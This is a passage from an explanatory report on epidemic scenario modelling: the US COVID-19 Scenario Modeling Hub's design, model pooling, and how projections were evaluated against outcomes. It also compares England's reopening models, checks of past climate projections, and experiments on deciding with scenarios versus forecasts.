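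Two axes are few for something as complicated as an epidemic, but each extra two-level axis doubles the number of scenarios. Three axes give eight scenarios and ten give 1,024, and every team has to project weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths for each scenario in each state. The designers sometimes compromised by combining factors. Round 2 had three policy variables (social distancing, masks and vaccine supply), and according to Runge and colleagues, the hub kept only the most optimistic and most pessimistic combinations. This kept the round manageable, but nobody could tell from the results how much masks alone had contributed.

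### Choices and unknowns

The rows of the Round 9 table are policy options that officials can choose between, and the columns are possibilities they can't control. Officials should therefore compare A with B, and C with D, because comparing A with D would mix the effect of the vaccine with the effect of the variant.

Whether a factor is a choice or an unknown depends on the reader. A recommendation to vaccinate is a choice for CDC but an unknown for a hospital manager, who has to plan staffing around whatever CDC decides. The classification can also change over time. Runge and colleagues classed vaccination and social distancing as choices in the hub's early rounds, but as unknowns by May 2021, because health agencies seemed resigned to what people would do.

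Of the hub's first 17 rounds, six crossed a choice with an unknown, three varied only choices and eight varied only unknowns. Runge and colleagues consider the first kind the most important for decisions because it tests whether the best option depends on the unknown. If vaccination is the best option under both assumptions about the variant, officials can go ahead with it, but if it is best under only one, they have a reason to learn more about the variant before they decide.

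The preferred option did not change in any of the six rounds. Runge and colleagues call this a relief for decision makers but ask whether the designers had picked the unknowns that mattered most. Round 9 gives some reason to doubt that they had. In that round, the designers assumed that the vaccine would work as well against the new variant as against Delta, and they counted only cases, admissions and deaths. Because the comparison included neither the cost of vaccination nor a variant that could evade the vaccine, vaccination was almost certain to be preferred.

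For an unknown quantity, such as how many people will accept a vaccine, designers usually try to bracket the true value with one level below the likely value and one above it. Howerton and colleagues give the example of final vaccine coverage of 70% and 80%. If the real figure falls in between, and more vaccination always means fewer admissions, then a sound model's two projections will lie on either side of the actual number of admissions. A hospital can plan for the worse projection without knowing the exact coverage, which gives it a margin that a single best guess would not.

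Designers can take the levels from the ends of a published confidence interval, or from surveys if no estimate exists. Levels that are far apart are more likely to have the true value between them, and they make the factor's effect easier to see. But they leave a wide gap, and the outcome may not change in a straight line across it. The variant in Round 9 was what Borchering and colleagues call a hypothetical stress test, rather than an attempt at bracketing. It was a severe condition meant to show whether the vaccine's benefit would hold up.

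### How a model turns assumptions into a curve

Most of the hub's models were mechanistic. The simplest model of this type, known as SIR, divides a population into people who are susceptible, infected and recovered. If everyone recovers after a week, the model needs only one rule:

next week's infections = R × (S ÷ N) × this week's infections

Here N is the population, S is the number of people still susceptible, and R is the number of people each case would infect if everybody were susceptible. After each step, the modeller subtracts the new infections from S and applies the rule again.

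Take an invented town of 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are infected this week and 60,000 are still susceptible. R is 2 for the current variant and 3 for a variant that is 50% more transmissible. A vaccination campaign, if there is one, fully protects 6,000 of the susceptible people before the first step. The rule then gives four curves:

| Scenario | Infections per case in the first week | Highest weekly infections | Total over 26 weeks |
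|---|---|---|---|
| A: vaccination, current variant | 1.08 | 1,200 in week 4 | 14,400 |
| B: no vaccination, current variant | 1.20 | 2,030 in week 6 | 23,500 |
| C: vaccination, new variant | 1.62 | 6,620 in week 6 | 39,400 |
| D: no vaccination, new variant | 1.80 | 9,810 in week 5 | 48,800 |

Each wave ends without anyone changing their behaviour, because too few people are left to infect. In scenario B, infections stop growing once fewer than half the townspeople are susceptible, since 2 × 0.5 = 1. Vaccinating 6,000 people prevents more than 9,000 infections with either variant, because people who avoid infection do not infect others.

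The table also shows that the rule leaves out how people respond to an outbreak. In scenario D, almost a tenth of the town catches the virus in a single week, and everyone carries on as usual. Real people would probably stay at home. Most teams in Round 9 made the same simplification, though two assumed that some people with symptoms would isolate themselves.

Modellers extend SIR by adding groups and rules. If recovered people gradually become susceptible again, the model can produce repeated waves. The hub's models also had to represent vaccination and competing variants, and many divided the population by age. Each addition gives the modeller a quantity to set in a scenario. A purely statistical model that extends past trends is harder to use this way, because those trends contain no information about a vaccine that no child has yet received.

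### One model in both hubs

Ajitesh Srivastava of the University of Southern California entered the same model, SIkJalpha, in both the forecast hub and the scenario hub, and it was one of the nine models in Round 9. Srivastava (2022), in *The Variations of SIkJalpha Model for COVID-19 Forecasting and Scenario Projections*, proves that SIR is a special case of it. SIkJalpha calculates new cases from the cases reported in recent blocks of time:

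new cases = (S ÷ N) × (β₁ × cases in the latest block + β₂ × cases in the block before + …)

The k in the name is the number of blocks and J is their length. For cases, Srivastava used two blocks of seven days. The β values measure how strongly each block drives new infections, and the model estimates them from past data. Alpha gives recent data more weight in that estimate. With an alpha of 0.9 per day, an error from a week ago counts about half as much as one from today.

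The two hubs required different assumptions about future events. In early 2021, Srivastava's forecasts extended the previous two weeks' vaccinations in a straight line, which is reasonable for four weeks. For scenarios lasting months, extending the line would eventually have put the number of people vaccinated above the number willing, so Srivastava used an S-shaped curve that levelled off at a share taken from surveys. The model represents restrictions in a scenario by scaling contacts between people up or down, and a new variant by an arrival date, a number of first cases and a degree of extra transmissibility.

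Some quantities, such as how well immunity protects against severe disease, were fixed in a scenario but uncertain in a forecast. For forecasts, Srivastava ran the model with each value the scenario hub suggested. Combining these values with other uncertain inputs typically gave 50 to 300 small scenarios, which Srivastava in effect treated as equally likely. The forecast's range came from their spread. The model's ranges for US deaths were still far too narrow, so the small scenarios must have missed much of what could go wrong.

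### Pooling the models without hiding their disagreement

Between four and nine teams modelled each of the hub's first 16 rounds, looking 12 to 52 weeks ahead. They worked independently at first, then compared results on a group call and could revise them. Loo and colleagues explain that the discussion helped teams notice when they had interpreted a scenario differently, and that working separately before and after it protected them from groupthink.

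The hub then had to combine the results for each scenario. Every team submitted 23 quantiles, which are values that the outcome should stay below with a stated probability, such as 2.5%, 50% or 97.5%. The two common ways to combine them can give very different estimates of the risk.

*Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two bell curves. Suppose they are two models' projections of a hospital's weekly admissions. The first has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and the second has a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 5.

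One method averages the quantiles. The two medians, 100 and 120, become 110, and every other pair of quantiles gets the same treatment. The result is a single bell curve with a mean of 110 and a standard deviation of 7.5. The other method, the linear opinion pool, averages the probabilities that the models give to each value x:

F(x) = ½F₁(x) + ½F₂(x)

F(x) is the probability that admissions are no higher than x. Drawing a number from the pool is like tossing a coin to choose a model and then drawing from that model's distribution. The pooled distribution has two peaks, one near 100 and one near 120.

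| | First model | Second model | Average of quantiles | Linear opinion pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 100 | 120 | 110 | 110 |
| 95% range | 80 to 120 | 110 to 130 | 95 to 125 | 84 to 128 |
| Chance of 105 to 115 | 24% | 16% | 50% | 20% |
| Chance of more than 125 | 0.6% | 16% | 2% | 8% |

Averaging the quantiles gives a 50% chance of between 105 and 115 admissions, an outcome that both models considered fairly unlikely. If the hospital has room for 125 patients, its manager would see a 2% risk of running out instead of 8%. The pool keeps the disagreement because its variance has two parts:

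variance of the pool = average of the models' variances + variance of their means

In this example that is 62.5 + 100 = 162.5, so most of the uncertainty comes from the gap between the models. Averaging the quantiles instead gives a variance of only 56.

The choice between pooling the models' distributions and averaging their quantiles depends on why the models disagree. If they are rival theories, one of which may be true, pooling is better because it keeps the gap between them, which is real information. If they are noisy estimates of the same thing, averaging is better because it should cancel the noise, while pooling will exaggerate the risk of extremes. Howerton and colleagues tested both cases with simulated epidemics in a population of 1,000. When some models assumed that immunity fades and others assumed that it lasts, pooling did better in 84% of comparisons for total infections.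 For the height of the first peak, which fading immunity barely affects, averaging did better in 54% of comparisons.

The scenario hub began by averaging quantiles and switched to the pool in spring 2021, after concluding that its models were more like rival theories. It usually trimmed the pool by dropping the highest and lowest probability at each value and averaging the rest, so that one odd model could not stretch the range too far. Pooling week by week can also hide a wave that every model projects. If three models each project a sharp wave but in different months, at least two of them will show few cases in any given week, so the pooled median can be almost flat.

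### What officials received

The hub published its Round 9 projections on 22 September 2021, using data up to 11 September. This was about five weeks before regulators authorised the vaccine for the age group and six weeks before the advisory committee recommended it. Borchering and colleagues estimated that, between November and mid-March, vaccinating children would have the following effects on the whole population:

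| | Without a new variant | With the new variant |
|---|---|---|
| Cases averted | 430,000 (7.2%) | 860,000 (10.1%) |
| Hospital admissions averted | 47,000 (8.7%) | 93,000 (11.8%) |
| Reduction in deaths | 9.2% | 12.3% |

The estimate for deaths without a new variant was too uncertain to rule out vaccination having no benefit. The modellers had also assumed that more than half of children aged 5 to 11 would have had two doses by mid-March, but only 26.3% had. Actual uptake fell between the two levels modelled, but the lower level was zero. For a given variant, the real benefit was probably smaller than the estimate in the table, though lower uptake would not have made vaccination the worse option.

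Officials could not have calculated these benefits by subtracting one scenario's range from another's. Suppose that, without vaccination, a mild winter brings 800 admissions and a harsh one 1,600, and that vaccination reduces these to 700 and 1,400. The two ranges mostly overlap, yet vaccination prevents an eighth of admissions in either winter. To see this, an analyst has to know which results in the two scenarios belong together, but the hub's teams submitted the quantiles for each scenario separately. *Robust Scenario Interpretation from Multi-model Prediction Efforts* (Lu and Srivastava, 2022) shows how to bound the difference by assuming that a harsh winter would be harsh in both scenarios. Where models allow it, Runge and colleagues recommend the more direct solution of running the scenarios in matched pairs that differ only in the policy.

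The hub consistently struggled to produce results quickly. It released them an average of five weeks after finalizing the scenarios, with a range of two to ten weeks. The Omicron variant made Round 10 obsolete before its release, and changes of variant invalidated the assumptions of half the rounds that the hub did publish.

Officials sometimes asked a follow-up question. In June 2022, Round 14 compared booster campaigns for different age groups. After the vaccine committee saw the results, the hub ran Round 15 to test whether an earlier start would help. According to Howerton and colleagues, the two rounds directly informed the decision that September to recommend updated boosters for a wide range of ages. CDC also began using the hub's scenarios for influenza. *Responding to the Return of Influenza in the United States* describes four scenarios for the 2022–23 season, which combined higher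 or lower vaccine impact with different levels of existing immunity. CDC used them alongside its forecasts.

The hub continued to work on vaccine policy after the emergency. In *Scenario projections of COVID-19 burden in the US, 2024-2025*, Loo, Jung and colleagues (2025) examined how much the country would gain by offering Covid-19 vaccines to everyone rather than only to people at high risk, which the vaccine committee has to consider when it makes recommendations. New hubs should also be quicker to set up with the shared software for collecting, combining and scoring results described in *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* (2025). The paper cites a survey in which 45 of 50 US states and territories said predictive modelling would be useful in the next public health emergency.

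### Scenarios without a model

Many scenario exercises use no equations. In the tradition Shell made famous, a group of experts and managers lists the forces that could shape the future and maps how each affects the others. The group often picks two forces that are both important and uncertain, crosses them to get four futures, and writes a story of how each might arise. The grid looks like the hub's, but the group fills it in by reasoning and argument.

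Runge and colleagues call this kind of work horizon scanning. It is meant to make people aware of plausible extremes and prompt them to think of new responses. In a related method, the tabletop exercise, officials play assigned roles and their decisions determine how the scenario branches. Governments have used tabletop exercises to rehearse for outbreaks of plague and foot-and-mouth disease, partly to find out whether agencies can work together.

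A story can include things for which modellers have no reliable equation. A narrative version of Round 9 might have followed parents who distrust the vaccine, a school board that closes classrooms after an outbreak, and nurses who resign. The hub's teams left out school closures in response to outbreaks, and they based vaccine uptake on that of older children instead of explaining it. But a hospital cannot work out from a story how many beds it needs or in which week. A story's parts can also be inconsistent without its author noticing. For example, an author can describe a vaccination campaign that stops a wave when, with the stated number of doses, infections would still grow. Scenario A in the invented town above has this problem, and it takes a calculation to see it.

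Because people choose the scenarios, both methods miss any danger that nobody thought to include. In Round 9, the designers included a more transmissible new variant and placed its arrival in the right month, but they gave it no ability to evade existing immunity, which turned out to be one of Omicron's most important features. To find such gaps, some analysts now have computers search thousands of combinations of assumptions for futures in which a policy fails. Planners may also want fewer than four scenarios, such as the single reasonable worst case that the UK government uses for contingency planning.

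## Checking scenarios against what happened

Omicron caused most US infections by late December 2021, but none of the four Round 9 scenarios included its ability to evade immunity. Comparing the projections directly with hospital admissions would therefore have mixed up errors in the assumptions with errors in the models. To separate them, an analyst has to estimate what would have happened if a scenario's assumptions had held.

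### Two errors that can cancel out

Howerton and Lessler show that the gap between a projection and the actual outcome is the sum of the two errors introduced earlier, model miscalibration and scenario deviation:

projection − actual outcome = (projection − outcome under the scenario's conditions) + (outcome under the scenario's conditions − actual outcome)

The first bracket is the miscalibration and the second is the scenario deviation. Suppose a scenario assumes that 80% of older people in a state are vaccinated. Suppose also that 80% coverage would in fact have led to 1,200 hospital admissions over the winter, but actual coverage is lower and the state has 1,500. The table compares three models' projections for the 80% scenario.

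| Projection | Miscalibration | Scenario deviation | Observed gap | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −200 | −300 | −500 | 500 |
| 1,200 | 0 | −300 | −300 | 300 |
| 1,500 | +300 | −300 | 0 | 600 |

The projection of 1,000 is wrong on both counts. The projection of 1,500 matches the actual number of admissions, but it comes from the worst of the three models, which overestimated admissions at 80% coverage by exactly as many as the shortfall in vaccination added. The last column is Howerton and Lessler's total error, which adds the absolute sizes of the two errors so that they can't cancel.

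In practice, nobody would know the figure of 1,200. An official who judged the models by their fit would keep the third one. The next time the question came up, that model would again greatly overestimate admissions at 80% coverage, which might make a worthwhile vaccination campaign look like a waste of money.

Rerunning the models with the coverage that occurred removes the scenario deviation, but it doesn't test whether they correctly predict the effect of changing coverage. Suppose coverage ended at 60%, and one model gives 1,500 admissions at 60% and 1,200 at 80%, while another assumes the vaccine has no effect and gives 1,500 at both. The two models do equally well in the rerun, but only the first helps an official decide whether to pay for more vaccination.

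### Three ways to estimate the missing outcome

Howerton and Lessler compare three methods of estimating a model's error under conditions that did not occur.

The simplest method is to evaluate only the scenarios that turned out to be close to reality, as if they were forecasts. The analyst has to decide how close is close enough. With a limit of five percentage points, the 80% scenario above would be excluded and the models would not be evaluated. With a limit of 25 points, it would be included, but the evaluation would attribute to the models 300 admissions that were due to low vaccination. The method also assumes that any remaining deviation does not affect the outcome, and it provides no information about the excluded scenarios.

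The second method uses differences between states. The modellers rerun each model with the coverage that each state reached, and record its error there. An analyst then fits a curve relating error to coverage and uses it to estimate the error at 80% coverage. This would reveal the flaw in the model that treats the vaccine as useless, because its projections would be too low in states with little vaccination and too high in states with a lot. The method assumes that coverage varied between states for reasons unrelated to the models' errors. It also relies on the modellers to rerun their models without using anything they have learned since, although they have an incentive to look good. Howerton and Lessler suggest preparing in advance a simple stand-in for each model that could supply the projection for any level of coverage.

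*Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) includes a rerun of this kind. The researchers gave their model the restrictions that a government actually adopted in autumn 2020 and projected hospital admissions four weeks ahead from 13 weekly starting points, each time withholding all later admissions data. The model reproduced the main turning points, including the downturn after a second national lockdown. At the longest horizon, it tended to overstate how far the restrictions reduced admissions. Hindsight is harder to exclude from a language model than from a set of equations, because the language model's training text may include accounts of the pandemic.

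In the third method, the analyst estimates the missing outcome by fitting a curve to the admissions and coverage that states recorded. The analyst uses the curve to estimate what each state's admissions would have been at 80% coverage, then compares that estimate with the original projections, without having to rerun a model. But states with high coverage may also have older or more cautious residents, and the analyst has to adjust for such differences, as in any observational study of cause and effect. The method works better for a season's total than for weekly figures, which are harder to fit.

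To test the three methods, Howerton and Lessler simulated epidemics in 50 invented locations, so they knew the true errors. Actual vaccination coverage in each location was between 30% and 50%. The models being tested made projections for exactly 30% and exactly 50%, using slightly wrong estimates of how contagious the disease was and how people mixed.

The first method gave biased results in both scenarios. Locations with coverage closest to 30% still had more vaccination than that scenario assumed, and therefore smaller epidemics, so the projections looked too high even if the model was sound. In locations closest to 50%, coverage was lower than assumed, so the projections looked too low. Scenarios that bracket the likely value are useful for planning, but they make the simplest check biased in this way.

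The other two methods estimated the average error about equally well. A statistical test found no significant difference between the estimated and actual spread of errors across locations in 14 of 20 combinations of model and scenario for the second method, and in 10 of 20 for the third. This is a lenient standard with only 50 locations. The third method did well only when Howerton and Lessler supplied the disease's true contagiousness in each location, which a real analyst would not have.

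They nevertheless recommend the third method in most cases, alongside the second where possible. The second did slightly better in the simulation, but the recommendation is still reasonable because the simulated reruns were perfectly honest and the models had roughly the right structure. The second method has an advantage where outcomes depend on vaccination in a way that a statistical curve would miss, such as when an epidemic collapses once enough people are immune.

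Both methods require measurable conditions that differed from place to place. A vaccination rate qualifies, but a variant that reaches every state within a few weeks may not. Howerton and Lessler therefore advise designers to write an evaluation plan along with the scenarios, which would also make it harder to choose a test later that makes the scenarios look good. They accept that some useful scenarios will be impossible to evaluate.

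### The US hub's record

The largest evaluation of epidemic scenarios so far used the first method. In 2023, Howerton and colleagues assessed the 14 rounds that the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub had published by November 2022. Many of the researchers had run the hub or contributed models to it.

The evaluators began with the assumptions. Each of the 14 rounds had two axes, and they found data to check 19 of the 28. In 14 of those 19, the true value was between the two assumed levels or, if the assumption changed over time, was between them for most of the period. Vaccine uptake was harder to predict than the properties of known variants. Both assumed levels of uptake were too low in Round 7 and too high in Round 16, while the assumed transmissibility of known variants was consistent with most later estimates. The evaluators found no suitable data on how well people complied with masking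 and distancing, so the assumptions about restrictions in the early rounds remain unchecked.

Unexpected variants were the main reason the scenarios' assumptions failed. They overturned the assumptions of seven of the 14 rounds, at a mean of 22 weeks and a median of 16 weeks into the projection period. The evaluators excluded every week after such a variant had passed 50% of infections nationally. For each remaining week, they kept the scenario whose assumptions were closest to reality, or two if they could not choose between them. This left 31% of all combinations of scenario and week.

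For these combinations, they used the weighted interval score to compare the hub's ensemble with the Forecast Hub's no-change baseline and with the Forecast Hub's ensemble forecast for the same week, made four weeks earlier.

| | Cases | Hospital admissions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes inside the ensemble's 95% intervals | 79% | 80% | 78% |
| Outcomes inside a typical single model's 95% intervals | 40% | 42% | 42% |
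| Ensemble's score relative to the no-change model | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Ensemble's score relative to four-week forecasts | 1.48 | 1.41 | 2.04 |

The ensemble's intervals missed about one outcome in five instead of the expected one in twenty, and single models' intervals missed more than half. A health agency relying on one team's projections would have badly misjudged the risk of extremes, even in weeks when the scenario was close to reality.

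The ensemble's error was 39% to 58% lower than the no-change model's. The no-change model is easy to beat over several months, but the ensemble's error for cases in its worst round was more than three times as large.

The ensemble had 41% more error than the four-week forecasts for admissions and about twice as much for deaths, but the forecasts used much more recent data. For a week in late May, the hub's projection might date from February, whereas the forecast dated from late April. An official who had to order supplies in February could not have waited for the forecast. The comparison mainly shows how much accuracy planners can gain by updating their plans when newer forecasts arrive.

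The evaluators also checked whether the projections had the direction right. They classed each week as increasing, flat or decreasing by comparing it with two weeks earlier. For hospital admissions, a rise of more than 11% counted as an increase. The ensemble's median was correct 43% of the time, the same as the four-week forecasts. Random guessing would have been correct 33% of the time, and assuming that the current trend would continue would have been correct 34% of the time.

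Both did worst during increases, which matter most for hospitals. The ensemble's median identified only 24% of increases, showing no change in about half and a decrease in another 23%. This may be partly because pooling flattens waves that the models project at different times. Reading the trend from near the top of the projected range instead of the middle identified 46% of increases but raised more false alarms. Only 38% of the increases it signalled took place, compared with 45% for the median.

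### Why the hub succeeded on Omicron and failed on Delta

The hub's best results came in the first Omicron wave. Rounds 11 and 12 tracked the wave closely for about three months, and were the only rounds in which the ensemble beat the four-week forecasts for both cases and admissions over a long run of valid weeks. Howerton and colleagues are not certain why, but they point out that the designers had early data from South Africa, where the variant had already spread, and that all the designers' assumptions about it were nearly correct. Omicron also infected people so readily, whatever their existing immunity, that differences between states mattered less than usual. People's behaviour stayed fairly stable too.

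Rounds 6 and 7 dealt with the Delta variant and had the worst scores of any period. The designers had again assumed transmissibility levels above and below the true value, and in Round 6 they had done the same for vaccine uptake. The projections still missed the timing and size of the wave. Vaccine protection faded faster than the modellers expected, Delta differed from earlier variants in its severity and in the time between one infection and the next, and people had relaxed during a quiet early summer.

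The projections therefore failed on Delta mostly because the models were miscalibrated. The designers had chosen sensible values for the two factors they varied, but the models were wrong about factors outside the scenarios. Even so, the projections in these rounds showed that cases were likely to rise again. A government that needed to know whether to prepare for another wave would have got the right answer from them, despite their very poor scores.

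Round 13, in the spring of 2022, had a similar problem. Its assumptions about how long immunity lasted were consistent with later research, but its projections were poor. The round specified the average duration of immunity and the minimum level of protection, which was not enough to ensure that the models all represented the same scenario. Some gave very different results depending on exactly how immunity faded over time. The next three rounds correctly projected further waves and their approximate size, but not their timing.

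Howerton and colleagues warn that choosing the closest scenarios afterwards may favour the hub over the forecasters. A forecaster must commit to a single view of the future, whereas the hub's modellers made projections for four sets of conditions, and the evaluators later discarded those that had not come about. The evaluators chose based on the assumptions rather than the results, so they did not simply select the best projections, but the hub still had an advantage.

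Some errors also appear to have cancelled out, as in the projection of 1,500 admissions above. If the models were well calibrated, the scenarios closest to reality should have had the best scores. They did in 24 of 42 combinations of round and outcome. In the other 18, the ensemble did better under less realistic assumptions, or when the evaluators also counted the weeks after a new variant had invalidated the scenarios' assumptions. Howerton and colleagues acknowledge that their ensemble was sometimes right for the wrong reasons. They suggest rerunning the models with updated assumptions as a better test.

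None of these scores show whether the hub was right about the effects of policy. A model that overestimates admissions by 20% both with and without a vaccination campaign will score poorly but correctly estimate the percentage of admissions the campaign prevents. Even a model that underestimates the vaccine's effect can score well if few people are vaccinated. Round 9's estimate of the benefit of vaccinating children could be badly wrong without affecting its scores much. Howerton and colleagues leave the evaluation of policy effects for separate research.

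### England's reopening models

In 2021, modellers produced six sets of projections for the government as it lifted England's third lockdown in steps. Keeling, Dyson and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of the 2021 COVID-19 roadmap projections against public health data*, checked the projections from their own group at the University of Warwick, one of three groups that contributed to most of the sets. They argued that no projection could account for unforeseeable changes in behaviour or the virus, so they asked whether the results had been close enough to be useful and did not calculate scores.

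Their account is valuable because it explains which assumptions were wrong each time and in which direction.

| Date of projections | Assumptions that raised projected admissions | Assumptions that lowered them | How admissions compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | People mix too soon; vaccines protect too little | No Delta variant; vaccination too fast | Roughly the right scale |
| 29 March | People mix too soon | No Delta variant | Very close to one version until late July |
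| 4 May | People mix too soon | No Delta variant | Higher than the central projection |
| 8 June | People mix too soon; vaccines protect too little against Delta | None identified | Lower than the default projection |
| 6 July | Varied across seven scenarios | Varied across seven scenarios | Mostly inside the combined range |
| 12 October | Varied across scenarios | No new variant | Higher, first from Delta and then Omicron |

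The March projections resemble the invented case of the model that looked perfect, because two errors roughly cancelled. The modellers expected people to return to normal life faster than they did, which raised the projections. They also left out Delta, which they later estimated was 67% more transmissible than the Alpha variant it replaced, and this omission lowered the projections. In the version that assumed slightly less transmission in summer, the central line followed hospital admissions almost exactly until the peak in late July.

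In the May projections, the same two errors no longer cancelled out. People behaved more cautiously than in any case the modellers considered, but admissions still rose above the central projection because Delta was spreading so fast. Each infected person was infecting about one other at the time, and at that level a small error can determine whether a model shows a flat line or exponential growth.

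The June projections included Delta and tested three levels of vaccine protection against it. Later studies supported the most optimistic level. With that assumption and the reopening date the government eventually chose, admissions stayed inside the 95% interval until September. The default assumption produced a much faster rise than England experienced. Such differences are hard to avoid early on, because a model's results are very sensitive to the level of vaccine protection assumed. For example, raising protection against death from 98% to 99% halves the number of deaths among vaccinated people.

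By separating these errors, the modellers learned that people had become cautious quickly when the government imposed restrictions but relaxed only gradually when it lifted them. A single score would have hidden this pattern, which contradicted their assumption that people would mix more as soon as the law allowed it. From July, the Warwick group modelled a slower return to normal. It still did not foresee the surge in mixing during that summer's European football championship, or the sudden drop soon afterwards when large numbers of people received alerts to isolate from the health service's contact-tracing app.

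Keeling and colleagues conclude that the projections were a useful guide to policy because hospital admissions up to September generally fell inside the 95% intervals. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the intervals were wide, especially months ahead, and the July range combined seven assumptions about behaviour. The modellers were also judging their own work and had not said in advance what would count as failure. The statistical methods that Howerton and Lessler prefer would have been difficult to apply because all of England reopened on the same dates, leaving no regions with a different policy to compare.

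### Climate projections with the actual emissions

Climate scientists have an easier task in one respect, because greenhouse gas emissions, their most important scenario assumption, have a fairly simple effect on global temperature over a few decades. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) used this relationship to check projections published since 1970. Howerton and Lessler liken the approach to their third method.

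The key quantity is forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. Scientists measure it in watts per square metre. Hausfather and colleagues compared how much warming each model produced for a given increase in forcing with how much the world really experienced. They expressed the result as the warming that would accompany a doubling of carbon dioxide, which adds about 3.7 watts per square metre:

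implied warming = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

Suppose a climate projection assumes that forcing will grow by 0.6 watts per square metre each decade and gives 0.3°C of warming per decade. Forcing actually grows by 0.4, and the world warms by 0.2°C per decade. The projected warming was 50% too high because the emissions assumptions were wrong. The model was right about how the climate responds, since the ratio of warming to forcing is 0.5 in both cases, which implies 1.85°C of warming for a doubling of CO2.

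In a direct comparison of temperatures, 10 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. Four of the others showed too much warming and three too little. After Hausfather and colleagues allowed for the difference in forcing, 14 of the 17 were consistent. "Consistent" means that the difference from observations could have been zero, given the uncertainty in both. That uncertainty is large, so some projections counted as consistent without being especially accurate.

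The team also gave each projection a skill score, on which 1 is perfect and anything below 0 is worse than assuming no change. The table shows some of the scores for temperature alone alongside those that allow for forcing.

| Projection | Skill on temperature | Skill allowing for forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Manabe, 1970 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario A | 0.38 | 0.81 |
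| Hansen, 1988, Scenario B | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario C | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| Average of all projections | 0.69 | 0.69 |

James Hansen's projections are the best known, because they featured in testimony to the US Congress in 1988. Scenario B, which Hansen's team considered the most plausible of the three, overestimated later warming by about 54%. Critics cited this as evidence that climate models exaggerate, but part of the error came from the scenario's assumptions about emissions. Forcing grew 27% faster in the scenario than in reality, mainly because it assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons, a group of industrial gases. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 suggests that the model still produced about a fifth too much warming for each unit of forcing, which was within the uncertainty.

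The 1970 projections, by contrast, matched later temperatures very well, but partly by luck. The models treated the atmosphere as adjusting to extra forcing at once, when the oceans actually absorb heat and delay the warming. This made the models too sensitive. They also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, so their forcing was too low. As in England's March projections, the two errors offset each other. The adjustment did not change the average skill score, because it revealed roughly as much error in some projections as it removed from others.

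RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, said the results should increase confidence that current models are "getting things right for mostly the right reasons", and "mostly" is a fair qualifier given the 1970 models. Hausfather and colleagues note that the test covers only global average temperature and works poorly when assumed emissions are very different from real ones. It also worked poorly for Hansen's Scenario C, which held forcing roughly constant after 2000. Because the oceans were still warming in response to earlier forcing, the simple ratio no longer described the model's physics, and the scenario's skill fell to 0.28.

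A more recent check of sea level found another case of partly cancelling errors. Torbjörn Törnqvist and a colleague compared projections from the mid-1990s with three decades of satellite measurements. Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* reports that the accuracy surprised them. According to heise online's *Climate change*, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, gave 8 centimetres as the most likely rise in its 1996 assessment, and satellites have since measured 9. But the projection underestimated the contribution from melting ice sheets by 2 centimetres, so it must have overestimated the other contributions by about 1. A coastal planner can't count on that offset continuing. If ice sheets supply a growing share of the rise, a model with the same weakness will underestimate the total by more.

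## Experiments on how people decide with scenarios or forecasts

An accurate projection helps a government only if officials draw the right conclusion from it, and that depends partly on how advisers present it. Researchers can test the effect of presentation by giving two groups the same problem and presenting the advice as forecasts to one and as scenarios to the other.

*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) compared scenarios with forecasts in an experiment on managing a fishery. Participants had to recommend a management strategy that met several objectives despite great uncertainty. They used either a forecast or a scenario version of a computer tool that encouraged them to explore a large set of options. The two groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group chose robust strategies, meaning ones that performed well over the full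 range of uncertainties, significantly more often. Gong and colleagues think this was largely because the scenario group paid more attention to worst-case futures. The summary that RAND published doesn't give the size of the difference or the participants' backgrounds.

Columbia Climate School's *Subaward* describes the project's original plan. Participants would set catch limits for a hypothetical fishery, knowing that scientists disagreed about how many fish it could sustainably yield. One version of the tool would present best-estimate probabilities and the other a set of alternative scenarios. One adaptive strategy would satisfy the conflicting objectives under a wide range of assumptions, but the initial options would not include it. The researchers expected scenarios to help people find it. In the experiment, the two groups explored in similar ways, so the scenarios seem to have affected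 which options people preferred more than which ones they considered.

### Better judgement or excess caution

Whether the scenario group chose better depends on how likely the bad futures were and how much the group gave up to protect against them. In an invented example, a fishery's stock is either productive or poor, and a manager scores each policy from 0 to 100.

| Policy | Score if stock is productive | Score if stock is poor | Average if productive is 50% likely | Average if productive is 90% likely |
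|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large fixed quota | 100 | 20 | 60 | 92 |
| Small fixed quota | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Start small, then raise the quota if the stock holds up | 85 | 55 | 70 | 82 |

The adaptive policy in the last row is the robust choice because it does fairly well in both cases. It has the best average at even odds, but the large quota has a better average once the chance of a productive stock exceeds 70%. A manager who is 90% sure of a productive stock and still chooses the adaptive policy gives up 10 points on average to protect against a collapse, which could be sensible or too cautious. A manager who considers only the worst case would choose the small quota, which has the worst average if the stock is probably productive.

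The planned fishery task could not separate good judgement from caution. The researchers had defined the adaptive strategy as the correct decision in advance, and had designed the fishery so that this strategy would succeed at almost any true yield. A participant could choose it after weighing all the futures carefully, or simply out of fear of the worst one. To tell these reasons apart, an experimenter would have to make the bad future less likely or the adaptive strategy more expensive, and see whether the scenario group switched.

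The forecast group's decision may also have been reasonable, since choosing the option with the best average makes sense for anyone who trusts the probabilities. But if experts disagree about the yield, a best estimate makes the odds seem better known than they are. The experiment is therefore good evidence that presentation can change a decision, but weaker evidence that scenarios improve one. Several of the researchers also worked at RAND, which has a stake in robust methods.

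### Letting a computer choose the bad futures

If scenarios work by drawing attention to bad futures, the choice of futures matters a great deal. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) tested scenario discovery, which uses a computer to search for futures in which a policy fails.

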